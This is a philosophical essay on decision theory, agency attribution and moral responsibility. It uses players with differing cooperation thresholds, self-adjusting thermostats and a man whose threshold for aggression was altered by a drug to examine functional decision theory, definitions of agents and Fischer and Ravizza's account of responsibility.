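$$\mathrm{FDT}(P,G,x)=\underset{a}{\operatorname{argmax}}\ \mathbb{E}\big(V\mid \mathrm{do}(\mathrm{FDT}(\underline{P},\underline{G},\underline{x})=a)\big)$$

Here $P$ contains her beliefs and how she values outcomes, $G$ is a diagram of what depends on what, and $x$ is what she has observed. The underlined letters stand for the entry in her model of the world that represents her function's output for those inputs. For each action $a$, she supposes that this output is $a$, uses the diagram to work out what else would be different, and calculates the expected value $V$. She then takes the action with the highest value.

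An observation enters this formula as an input in an unusual way. A causal decision theorist who receives a blackmail letter updates her beliefs and then compares her acts. A functional decision theorist instead keeps the same function and chooses its output for "letter received" rather than its output for "no letter".

Levinstein and Soares (2020), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, list the agent's probabilities, utilities and observations as inputs. If a player's threshold follows from these, it isn't part of the function, and two players with different thresholds can have the same decision procedure. This doesn't help cooperation much, because Levinstein and Soares claim only that copies of a function must give the same output for the *same* input, and these players have different inputs.

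Yudkowsky and Soares give an example in which the inputs differ. A woman may have a lesion that causes cancer and also makes people enjoy smoking. Smoking itself is harmless in this example. Her utility function depends on whether she has the lesion, so the paper gives her two possible "decision functions", although both come from the formula above. When she imagines a different output for one, she leaves the other's output unchanged.

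In *On Functional Decision Theory*, a referee report that he later published, Schwarz questions whether we can always imagine functional decision theory recommending a different act in one problem while holding its recommendation in another fixed. If we can't, he warns, the theory will sometimes recommend an act in one problem because of the advantages of a different act in another. Yudkowsky and Soares have no general answer, and they describe finding out how such recommendations depend on one another as perhaps the largest open problem for their theory.

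### Thresholds of 0.6 and 0.8

Suppose Ana cooperates if she thinks the other player will cooperate with probability at least 0.6, while Ben requires 0.8. Both estimate the probability at 0.7. Write $C(p,\theta)$ for the rule "cooperate if the estimate $p$ is at least the threshold $\theta$". Then $C(0.7,0.6)$ is "cooperate" and $C(0.7,0.8)$ is "defect", so Ana gets 0 and Ben gets 4. (They can both keep this estimate only if they don't know each other's thresholds, which are private, like the costs in Harsanyi's types.)

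A player who cared only about the payoffs wouldn't have such a threshold, because defecting always pays 1 more. So suppose that both players feel guilty if they defect against someone who cooperates, and that this guilt costs them $g$. Cooperating is then worth $3p$ and defecting is worth $3p+1-gp$, so a player who takes the other's action as given should cooperate when

$$p\geq\frac{1}{g}$$

Ana's threshold of 0.6 corresponds to guilt that costs her about 1.67, and Ben's threshold of 0.8 to guilt that costs him 1.25.

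If Ana is choosing a single output, she is choosing $C(0.7,0.6)$. Ben's action is $C(0.7,0.8)$, so she can imagine changing hers without changing his. Her choice still wouldn't settle his if the thresholds were built into the rules, because their actions would then be outputs of different functions. If Ben's threshold were also 0.6, their actions would be the same output, and her choice would settle both.

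Ana can infer slightly more if she knows that Ben has the same estimate and a higher threshold. If he cooperates, she will too, because her threshold is lower. If she defects, he must be defecting as well. But she needs to infer from her own cooperation that he will cooperate, and she can't.

Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version of their theory in which an agent chooses a whole policy and then applies it to what she has observed. They think this matters in some problems with several agents. Suppose that Ana and Ben's shared reasoning selects the whole two-argument rule, so that it fixes both of their actions. At an estimate of 0.7, there are four possibilities, with the cost of guilt included:

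| Ana's action, at threshold 0.6 | Ben's action, at threshold 0.8 | Value to Ana | Value to Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| cooperate | cooperate | 3 | 3 |
| cooperate | defect | 0 | 2.75 |
| defect | cooperate | 2.33 | 0 |
| defect | defect | 1 | 1 |

Both players prefer mutual cooperation to anything else. Their original rule, $C$, has Ana cooperating and Ben defecting, so choosing the whole rule means abandoning $C$, at least when the estimate is 0.7. Sharing $C$ wasn't enough to make them both cooperate, because they also had to be willing to replace it, and each had to expect the other to replace it in the same way.

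Whether the theory allows this choice depends on where the thresholds come from. Suppose the players feel no guilt, but each has an employer who hands her a card with a required confidence on it. One card has 0.6 and the other has 0.8, and each player is equally likely to get either. The number on the card is an observation, so one policy covers both cards. Before anyone reads a card, the four possibilities in the table are worth 3, 2, 2 and 1 on average, so the best policy is to cooperate whichever card she gets. Thresholds that come from guilt are different, because guilt is part of the players' utilities, and a policy that maps observations to actions doesn't cover what somebody with other utilities would do. Ana can then choose a policy for everything she might observe without choosing anything for Ben.

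### Two calculators and a minus sign

The philosopher William MacAskill, in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, objects that there is often no fact about whether two systems run the same algorithm. He imagines an ordinary calculator and a foreign one that differs only in that it shows a minus sign exactly when the ordinary one doesn't. If the sign means "negative" in the foreign country, the second calculator works out the sum and then reverses its sign, which is a different algorithm. If the sign means "positive" there, the two calculators run the same algorithm and only the notation differs.

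MacAskill thinks nothing about the calculators themselves determines which description is right. The three-level gate that could compute AND or OR is indeterminate in the same way, but here the indeterminacy affects what somebody should do. If it is arbitrary whether Ana's twin runs her algorithm, it is also arbitrary whether functional decision theory advises her to cooperate.

He expects the same problem for *similar* algorithms, and that case matters more for thresholds. If Ana's threshold were 0.6 and Ben's were 0.601, they would decide differently only when their estimate was at least 0.6 and below 0.601. Their inputs would still differ, so the claim about copies wouldn't apply to them. Levinstein and Soares accept that their theory needs an account of similarity between related algorithms, and that nobody has a complete one.

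Defenders of the theory have replied that it is well defined in some simplified settings, such as one where agents reason about what they can prove. They add that probabilities are partly subjective too, and that anyone who thinks the mind is a kind of computation already needs facts about which computation a system performs. These replies weaken the objection, but they don't show how to compare a player whose threshold is 0.6 with one whose threshold is 0.8.

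A "pragmatic" version of functional decision theory declines to define sameness at all. An agent looks for a way to relabel inputs and outputs so that her decision function $f$ matches some other process $g$:

$$\tau(f(x))=g(\sigma(x))$$

Here $\sigma$ relabels the inputs and $\tau$ relabels the outputs. For the calculators, $\sigma$ leaves every sum unchanged and $\tau$ reverses the sign of every answer. The match holds whatever the minus sign means, so the agent doesn't need to know what it means. She acts on a match only if she can find it, has good evidence for it and gains from using it. Otherwise she reasons like a causal decision theorist.

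This works well for the calculators, because anyone who sees one display can work out the other. Whether it helps with thresholds is less clear. Relabelling only "cooperate" and "defect" can't match Ana to Ben, because they act alike at estimates of 0.5 and 0.9 but differently at 0.7. Relabelling the estimates can match them perfectly if we stretch the range from 0 to 0.6 onto 0 to 0.8 and squeeze the range from 0.6 to 1 onto 0.8 to 1. But this links Ana's choice at 0.7 to the choice Ben would make at 0.85. Ben's estimate is actually 0.7, so she gains nothing from that link.

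The pragmatic version also accepts matches that cover only some inputs. Ana and Ben match at estimates below 0.6 and at 0.8 or above, but not in between. At 0.7 they must fall back on causal reasoning, so Ana cooperates and Ben defects, as before.

If Ana doesn't know the other player's threshold, she can weight a possible match by its probability. Ignore guilt, and let $q$ be the probability that the other player's action would follow hers. Otherwise he cooperates with some fixed probability $r$. The advantage of cooperating is

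$$\big[3q+3r(1-q)\big]-\big[q+(1-q)(3r+1)\big]=3q-1$$

So she should cooperate if $q$ is above one third, whatever $r$ is. She doesn't have to decide whether a player with a different threshold has the same procedure.

Ana still needs a good value for $q$, and a record of past games may mislead her. If she and Ben always share an estimate, and every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely, they will act alike 80 per cent of the time. But that could be only because they respond to the same evidence, as two thermostats in one house usually switch on together. When the estimate is 0.7, Ben defects whatever Ana does, so the right value of $q$ is 0.

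## Attributing agency after a threshold has moved

When somebody turns a dial from 20 to 22 and a heater comes on, we may want to know which agent, if any, decided that it should. Kenton and colleagues count a system as an agent if it would change its policy if its actions had different effects. On this view, an agent acts for reasons. A firm sets a price because it expects a profit, and it would probably set a different one if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that is exactly the right size to block a pipe stops the water as well as any plug, but it isn't an agent, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

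### The reversed heater

A thermostat by itself isn't an agent on this definition, because it would keep running a heater that had started to cool the room. The thermostat and its designers together are an agent, because the designers would have built it differently if they had known the heater would cool the room.

To adapt the cooling unit to this case, the designers would have had to reverse the comparison, so that the unit ran above 20 instead of below it. No change to the threshold does that. Raising the set-point to 22, for example, only makes the unit run more often.

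The drawback of including the designers is that nearly everything people make or choose for a purpose then counts as an agent when taken together with the person who made or chose it. A rock that a plumber picks to block a pipe qualifies, because the plumber would have picked a bigger one for a wider pipe. Kenton and colleagues accept this, because simple systems often get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them. But it means that we can't say whether a thermostat is an agent until we specify whether we mean the device alone or the device together with its makers.

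### Is the dial setting a decision?

Kenton and colleagues also give a test for identifying decisions in a causal model. It uses mechanism variables, which determine how each quantity depends on its causes. A variable is a decision if its mechanism responds to a change in how some valued outcome comes about, and this response disappears once the variable no longer affects anything. The outcome is valued for its own sake if the response remains when the outcome has no further effects.

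Take an owner who turns her dial for comfort. It has three settings, 18, 20 and 22, and the room normally settles at the one she chooses. She is most comfortable at 20, or at 22 when there is a draught. Before she sets the dial, an experimenter tells her how it works that day:

| How the dial works | Her setting without a draught | Her setting with a draught |
|---|---|---|
| The room settles at the setting $s$ | 20 | 22 |
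| The room settles at $40-s$ | 20 | 18 |
| The dial is connected to nothing | 20 | 20 |

When the dial works, she responds to the draught by turning it, in a direction that depends on the wiring. She leaves a dead dial alone, given Kenton and colleagues' assumption that an agent with several equally good options always picks the same one. Her response to the draught disappears when the dial has no effect, so the dial setting is her decision. She values her comfort for its own sake, because she would respond to the draught even if her comfort affected nothing else. She values the room's temperature only as a means to comfort, because she would stop caring how the dial worked if she felt equally comfortable at every temperature.

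The experimenter has to tell the owner about the changes, because she might keep turning up the dial if she didn't know it was dead. He also has to try more than one situation, because without a draught she chooses 20 in every row, which would suggest that the wiring doesn't matter to her.

If the model includes the threshold that reaches the relay, the heater's state is not a decision. The experimenter changes only how the dial produces that threshold. In all six cases the relay runs the heater whenever the room is below the threshold it receives, so the heater's mechanism stays the same. But if the model leaves out both the dial and the threshold, the heater's mechanism seems to change from "heat below 20" to "heat below 22" when the draught arrives. The heater's state then passes the test for a decision, although the owner is still the one deciding. Kenton and colleagues warn that this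 happens whenever a model omits a real decision, here the dial, because its immediate effects then look like decisions.

### A thermostat that adjusts its own set-point

Suppose the owner wants the room to average 20 degrees overnight, but the house loses heat so quickly that the average is always one degree below the set-point. She buys a thermostat that measures each night's average, $m_n$, and adds any shortfall to its own set-point:

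$$s_{n+1}=s_n+(20-m_n)$$

The set-point starts at 20. The first night's average is 19, so the set-point moves to 21. The next night's average is 20, and the set-point stays at 21.

If the thermostat's policy is its response to the current temperature, its policy has adapted from "heat below 20" to "heat below 21". But we can also add up all the adjustments and write a single rule for every night:

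$$\text{heat when}\quad x<20+\sum_{i=1}^{n}(20-m_i)$$

This rule never changes. Its inputs are the current temperature $x$ and the record of past averages. On this description, the thermostat has followed one policy from the start.

Under the first description, the thermostat's policy changes after it measures the results, but this isn't enough to make it an agent. Suppose the heater is reversed so that it cools the room, and the first night's average is 12. The thermostat raises its set-point by 8 to 28, so it runs the unit all night. If the next average is 10, it raises the set-point to 38. Its policy changes every night, but never in a way that would warm the room.

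This thermostat also fails the test for decisions. If somebody disconnects the heater, the set-point still rises every night, by 5 degrees if the weather keeps the room at 15 and by 2 if it keeps the room at 18. The rule responds to the room's temperature even when the heater can't change it, whereas the owner didn't adjust a dial that had no effect. The two descriptions therefore lead to the same conclusion about agency, because the policy either changes regardless of its effects or doesn't change at all.

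A better thermostat could also record whether the room warms or cools while the unit is running. If the unit warms the room, the thermostat runs it below 20 degrees. If the unit cools the room, it runs it only above 20, and if the unit has no effect, it leaves it off. To compare the three designs, put each of them in a room at 15 degrees:

| Thermostat | Unit after a week with a normal heater | Unit after a week with a reversed heater |
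|---|---|---|
| Fixed set-point of 20 | on | on |
| Adds shortfalls to its set-point | on | on |
| Tracks the unit's effect | on | off |

Only the tracking thermostat does what an informed designer would have wanted. It seems to meet Kenton and colleagues' definition without help from its designers, at least if its policy is its response to the current temperature. But it also has a single rule that covers its whole record: "run the unit if the record shows that this will bring the room closer to 20". If that rule is its policy, the policy stayed the same all week and even this thermostat did not adapt.

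### Every learner as one fixed function

The same redescription works for anything that learns. If a child burns her hand on a hot stove and never touches it again, we can say that her policy changed. We can also say that she always had one policy, which gives "touch" for histories without a burn and "don't touch" for histories with one. If that is her policy, a different stove would have changed her history but not her policy, and she, like everybody else, would fail Kenton and colleagues' definition.

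This way of describing learners is standard in some theoretical work. Abel, Precup and colleagues (2023), in *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning*, define an agent as a function $\lambda$ from its history of actions and observations to a probability for each possible action. They see no real distinction between an agent and a policy. They then bring learning back by describing an agent as something that switches between simpler agents. A *learning rule* $\sigma$ picks one of these for each history $h$, and the agent does whatever that one would do:

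$$\lambda(h)=\sigma(h)(h)$$

They prove that every agent can be described in this way using infinitely many different sets of simpler agents, none of which includes the agent itself.

The theorem applies even to an ordinary thermostat fixed at 20. Compared with two simpler devices, one that always runs the heater and one that never does, the thermostat behaves as if it switched to the first whenever the room fell below 20 and to the second whenever the room warmed up. It keeps switching all winter, so relative to these two devices it never stops learning. If the simpler devices are instead thermostats with fixed set-points, the thermostat that adds shortfalls switches once, from 20 to 21, and then stops. By choosing what to compare a device with, we can therefore make a simple one look as if it never stops learning, or make a learner look like a fixed rule.

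*Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) distinguishes between *agent*, *policy* and *learning rule*. A fixed scheme sorts histories into a finite number of states, a policy maps states to actions, and the learning rule uses the full history to choose a policy. For the tracking thermostat, the state could be the current temperature, and the policies could be "run below 20", "run above 20" and "stay off". The thermostat then adapts by changing its policy. But somebody has to choose the states first, and if the states include last week's record, the thermostat again has only one policy.

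We can avoid part of the problem by looking at actions before deciding what to call a policy. After a week with a reversed heater, the tracking thermostat leaves the heater off at 15 degrees, when it would otherwise have turned it on. Under both descriptions, this action has changed and the change helps keep the room near 20. This is most of what we want to know when we ask whether a system adapts to the consequences of its actions. We still have to specify how much experience the system gets and which circumstances count as the same, but these are easier to agree on than the meaning of "policy".

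In 2022, Kenton and colleagues used reinforcement learning as another example. Most trained programs had frozen policies and would adopt a different one only if somebody retrained them, so Kenton and colleagues counted the training process as an agent, but generally not the trained policy. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, report that most deployed reinforcement-learning systems still stop learning once they are in use. One of their exceptions is Cursor Tab, a program that suggests code and handles over 400 million requests a day. Its developers train it on how users respond to its suggestions, in cycles of 1.5 to 2 hours. An observer would probably find a frozen policy in ten minutes of study, but would see it keep changing over a week.

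A model's behaviour can change even when its parameters are frozen. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025) describes large language models as adapting to context, because their responses depend on the conversation so far while their parameters stay the same. Suppose such a model controls a heater and reads a log of room temperatures. If the log shows that the room cools whenever the unit runs, the model may leave the unit off in a cold room. Its parameters fix how it responds to the log, much as the tracking thermostat's program fixes how the thermostat responds to its record. To find out whether the model would adapt, we have to reverse the heater so that it cools the room, and see what the model does.

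### Does frame-dependence make the choice arbitrary?

Abel and colleagues argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that no definition can avoid such choices. They start from an account in which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts what it does to pursue that goal. An observer needs a prior commitment to judge whether a system meets each condition, and the four commitments make up a reference frame. Abel and colleagues claim that many systems are adaptive in one frame and not in another. They cite the engineer Lotfi Zadeh, who argued in 1963 that every system is adaptive with respect to something, so the useful question is what it is adaptive to.

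Attributing a goal also requires a commitment, because it is easy to find a goal that fits any behaviour. We could say that a rock has the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. Mathematically, if we assign every outcome a value of zero, whatever a system does is optimal. An observer who wants to attribute a more interesting goal needs a further principle for choosing one.

Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, object that frame-dependence makes agency a property of a perspective rather than an objective feature of a system. But a quantity can depend on a frame without the observer deciding its value. A passenger who walks forward at 5 km/h in a train moving at 100 km/h has a speed of 5 km/h relative to the train and 105 km/h relative to the track. Once we choose a frame, we find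 her speed by measuring it. Similarly, if we define a policy as a response to the current temperature, the tracking thermostat adapts to a reversed heater and the ordinary one doesn't, regardless of who observes them. The comparison is imperfect because physicists have an exact formula for converting speeds between frames, while Abel and colleagues leave a mathematical definition of their frames to later work.

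They call the choice of frame "arbitrary". The system's behaviour doesn't determine which frame we should use, but some frames can still be better than others for a given purpose. All three thermostats adapt if every change of output counts as adaptation, and none of them does if a policy covers the whole history. Neither frame helps a builder who wants a thermostat that can cope with a miswired heater. A frame that separates the tracking thermostat from the other two is better for her purpose.

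Abel and colleagues leave open how to choose a frame, but they suggest that the philosopher Daniel Dennett's work could supply a principle. In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), Dennett described three ways to predict what a system will do. We can use its physics, use what it was designed to do, or assume that it has beliefs and desires and will act sensibly on them. Dennett called the last of these the *intentional stance*, and the criterion for adopting it is roughly whether it is useful for prediction or explanation.

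For an ordinary thermostat in a working house, the intentional stance adds little. "It wants the room at 20 and believes that it is at 19" predicts that the heater will come on, but so does the shorter "it runs the heater below 20". If somebody reverses the heater so that it cools the room, the intentional stance predicts the wrong behavior. Something that wanted warmth and could see the room getting colder would turn the unit off, but the thermostat leaves it on. The stance is more useful for predicting what the owner will do. If we know only that she turns up the dial when she is cold, we can't predict what she will do when the heater breaks. If we also know that she wants to be warm, we can guess that she will light a fire, put on a coat or call a technician.

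Attributing a goal to a system is justified only if the goal predicts behaviour in circumstances we haven't observed. Kenton and colleagues criticise a 2018 proposal by Laurent Orseau and colleagues on related grounds. The proposal treats a system as an agent if attributing a goal to it allows a shorter description of its behaviour. When a system makes only one choice between two actions, the description is already so short that a goal can't shorten it. And because the proposal considers only what a system actually does, the rock in the pipe could count as an agent.

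Which interpretation is useful also depends on who is predicting. *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) notes that interpretations of this kind may vary with the level of agency an observer assumes. A guest who knows nothing about the wiring may predict well by supposing that the thermostat wants 20 degrees, while an engineer doesn't need that idea. But whether the guest's predictions come true doesn't depend on what she assumes. She will be wrong if she expects the thermostat to turn off a reversed heater.

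### Recent classifications of the thermostat

The thermostat is a favourite test case, and recent papers classify it in several ways:

| Source | Is an ordinary thermostat an agent? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Kenton and colleagues | no, unless we include its designers | it keeps its policy when the heater is reversed |
| Abel and colleagues (2025) | depends on the frame | boundary, goal and adaptation all need prior choices |
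| Miehling and colleagues | no | it has no model of outcomes and doesn't adapt |
| Kagan and colleagues | no | it doesn't process information in a way that changes with its own activity |

Miehling and colleagues build on Kenton and colleagues' definition but divide it into three requirements: an agent must generate actions towards an objective, represent how actions relate to outcomes, and adapt when that relation changes. The second requirement helps distinguish the self-adjusting thermostats. The one that adds shortfalls changes its set-point but has no representation of what the heater does, so it fails when the heater is reversed. The tracking thermostat has a very small representation, a record of whether the unit warms or cools the room.

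Kagan and colleagues want to classify systems by their internal workings, without relying on an observer's interpretation. Class I systems respond directly to their input and have no memory. Class II systems have internal states but follow fixed rules. Class III systems have rules that change as a result of their own activity. Being in Class III is necessary but not sufficient for being an agent.

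The thermostat is hard to place in their classification. They put it in Class I, "even one that dynamically adjusts a threshold", but also list on-off thermostats with feedback as an example of Class II. One of their criteria for Class I is that the input can be worked out from the output, apart from noise. An on-off thermostat doesn't meet this criterion, because the heater could be on when the room is at 5 degrees or at 19. A thermostat with a deadzone also has a simple memory, since the heater stays as it was between the two switching temperatures. The "thermostat" in their simulation does fit Class I, but it switches between two levels of amplification on a timer that ignores the input, and doesn't compare a room's temperature with a set-point.

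The thermostat that adds shortfalls could go in either of the higher classes. If its rule is "heat below $s$", earlier results change the rule, which suggests Class III. If the set-point is an internal state and the rule is how that state updates, the rule is fixed and the thermostat belongs in Class II. Kagan and colleagues reason the second way about the *memristor*, an electrical component whose resistance depends on the voltage it has received in the past. They put it in Class II because its resistance changes but the law governing the change doesn't. Their Class III example is a memristor with a slowly changing gain and bias. These also follow fixed equations, so if they were counted as internal states, that device could go in Class II too. The hierarchy therefore still depends on choosing what counts as an input and what counts as the rule, although it was meant to make agency independent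 of such choices.

Their measurements also involve a choice of time scale. To detect adaptation, they fit a straight line to the relation between input and output in overlapping stretches of about four seconds and check whether its slope drifts. They note that a much longer stretch could average the drift away. A four-second stretch would not reveal adaptation in a thermostat that changes its set-point once a night.

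Changing a set-point to reach a target is also different from choosing the target. Ferreira (2026) argues in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* that feedback control explains how a system stays close to its target, but not why that target matters or whether the system should be acting at all. Even the tracking thermostat has a target of 20 degrees because its owner wants 20.

### Whose decision was it?

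Suppose an ordinary thermostat turns on the heater at 22 degrees because its owner raised the set-point. One view is that this involves a real decision, which belongs jointly to the engineer and the owner rather than to the thermostat, even if the two have never met. The engineer worked out when a heater should run, the device implements her solution, and the owner supplied the value it uses.

This is an odd way to talk, but it is partly right, because the heater would have stayed off if either of them had acted differently. It doesn't follow that they are one agent. Kenton and colleagues' algorithm does combine agents that have the same goal. In one of their examples, a robot and the human it helps both want only what the human wants, and the algorithm assigns all their decisions to a single agent. Kenton and colleagues treat this as an error to correct in later work. If the engineer and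 the owner both care only about the owner's comfort, the algorithm could make the same mistake with them.

Asking which fact each person's actions explain is more informative. The philosopher Fred Dretske drew a useful distinction for this in *Explaining Behavior* (1988). A *triggering cause* starts a process, while a *structuring cause* explains why things were arranged so that this trigger would have this effect. When a room cools below 20 and the heater starts, the cooling is the triggering cause. The engineer's work is a structuring cause, because she arranged for a low reading to start the heater.

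Turning a thermostat's dial can be a triggering cause or a structuring cause, in Dretske's terms. If the room is at 21 degrees when the owner turns the dial from 20 to 22, the heater starts at once, and her action triggers it. If the room is at 23, the heater doesn't start until the room cools below 22 at midnight. The cooling is then the trigger, and turning the dial is a structuring cause, because it explains why a reading just below 22 was enough. The owner does the same thing in both cases, and the set-point is an input to the relay in both, so Dretske's distinction doesn't settle whether the threshold is an input or part of the rule. It does separate two explanations of what happened in the second case. The heater started at midnight because the room cooled below the set-point then, and it started at 22 degrees instead of 20 because the owner had turned the dial.

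Dretske treated learning as special because a system that learns can contribute to its own structuring causes. An ordinary thermostat's sensor controls the heater because an engineer who knew that it indicates temperature connected the two. In an animal that learns, an internal state can come to control a movement because of what that state indicated in the animal's past. The tracking thermostat is somewhere in between. An engineer gave it the ability to learn, but its own record explains why it now leaves a reversed unit off in the cold. That is some reason to attribute the change to the thermostat, though not to blame it for the result.

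Answerability can also be separate from control of the device. Ferreira, writing about AI assistants, distinguishes a *mandate*, revocable authority to act for somebody, from ownership, which includes the power to shut the system down. While a mandate is in force, answerability runs to the person who gave it. The same issue arises when an energy company adjusts its customers' thermostats on cold evenings. If a customer has agreed to let the company lower her set-point to 18, the change is partly her doing, although she didn't touch the dial. If the company lowers it after she has withdrawn her agreement, the change is the company's doing alone.

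### A person whose threshold somebody else altered

People can have their thresholds moved as well. Suppose Tom shoves anyone whose insults reach 8 on a scale from 0 to 10. Somebody secretly drugs his drink, which lowers this threshold to 5. A stranger then insults him at level 6, and Tom shoves him. Without the drug, Tom would have walked away.

On John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's influential account in *Responsibility and Control* (1998), a person is morally responsible for an action only if it comes from a *mechanism* that is the person's own and that responds to reasons. A mechanism is the process that led to the action, such as ordinary deliberation. To test whether it responds to reasons, we hold the mechanism fixed and imagine other cases in which the person has good reason to act differently. Using that mechanism, the person should recognise such reasons in an understandable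 pattern and, in at least one of these cases, act on them.

Fischer and Ravizza hold the actual mechanism fixed because of cases like this one. A scientist has hidden a device in a voter's brain that would force her to vote for one candidate if she were about to vote for the other. She votes for the first candidate after thinking it over, and the device does nothing. She couldn't have voted differently, but she still seems responsible. On their account, this is because her vote came from her own deliberation, which would have responded to reasons if the device hadn't been there. A forced vote would have come from a different mechanism, so it has no bearing on the one she used.

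To apply this to Tom, suppose that he is more careful in front of a police officer, which adds 3 to his threshold. Compare him with a second man, whose dose is so strong that he shoves anybody who insults him, whatever the reasons against it:

| | Insult of 6, nobody watching | Insult of 6, police officer watching |
|---|---|---|
| Tom without the drug | walks away (threshold 8) | walks away (threshold 11) |
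| Tom with the drug | shoves (threshold 5) | walks away (threshold 8) |
| Second man with the drug | shoves | shoves |

If the mechanism is "deliberation under this drug", Tom's mechanism still responds to reasons, since he would have walked away from the same insult in front of a police officer, but the second man's does not. Lowering a threshold is therefore different from making someone insensitive to reasons, and on this part of the account only insensitivity clearly removes responsibility.

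If the mechanism is simply "deliberation", the imagined cases can include evenings when nobody had been drugged. The second man may well have responded to reasons on those evenings, and he would then count as responsible for the shove. That seems wrong, so "deliberation" is too broad. But if the description is too narrow, nobody is responsible for anything. Fischer and Ravizza rule out one way of making it too narrow, which is to include the action in the description. "Deliberation that ends in a shove" ends in a shove in every case we can imagine, so it could never respond to reasons. This restriction doesn't help us choose between "deliberation" and "deliberation under this drug".

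Critics object that the account gives no general rule for telling when two cases involve the same mechanism. Fischer and Ravizza concede this, and presuppose that each action has a mechanism that is natural to pick out. This assumption may be good enough for the voter, because a device that forces a vote is plainly different from thinking about how to vote. It is less helpful for Tom, whose deliberation works as usual except for one number.

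The choice matters most for the requirement that the mechanism be Tom's own. On their account, people make a mechanism their own by taking responsibility for it, which means coming to see themselves as the source of what it leads to and as fair targets of praise or blame for it. They do this for a kind of mechanism, so they needn't repeat it for every action. Tom took responsibility for his ordinary deliberation long ago. He is therefore responsible for the shove if the drug only gave that mechanism a new threshold, but not if it gave him a new mechanism, because he has never taken responsibility for that one. The thermostat raised the same problem, but here the answer may affect whether somebody is punished.

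Blame can depend on whether the agent knew that the threshold had changed. When a bank's managers raise the minimum credit score and tell their clerk, she can consider the change, object to it or resign. If she keeps applying the new minimum, she shares responsibility for the refusals that follow. Tom couldn't consider the drug's effect or allow for it, because he didn't know that he had been drugged. That is a good reason to blame him less, and to blame whoever spiked the drink for the shove as well as for the drugging, even if we never settle how many mechanisms Tom had.

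If Tom learned what the drug did and took it again before going out, he would be responsible for that choice and probably for a shove that he could have foreseen. A patient whose brain stimulator makes her hastier in difficult choices can be in a similar position. Before anyone tells her about this effect, it is hard to blame her for a rash purchase. Once she knows, she can put off large purchases or ask her doctor to adjust the stimulator, and it becomes fairer to hold her responsible if she does neither.
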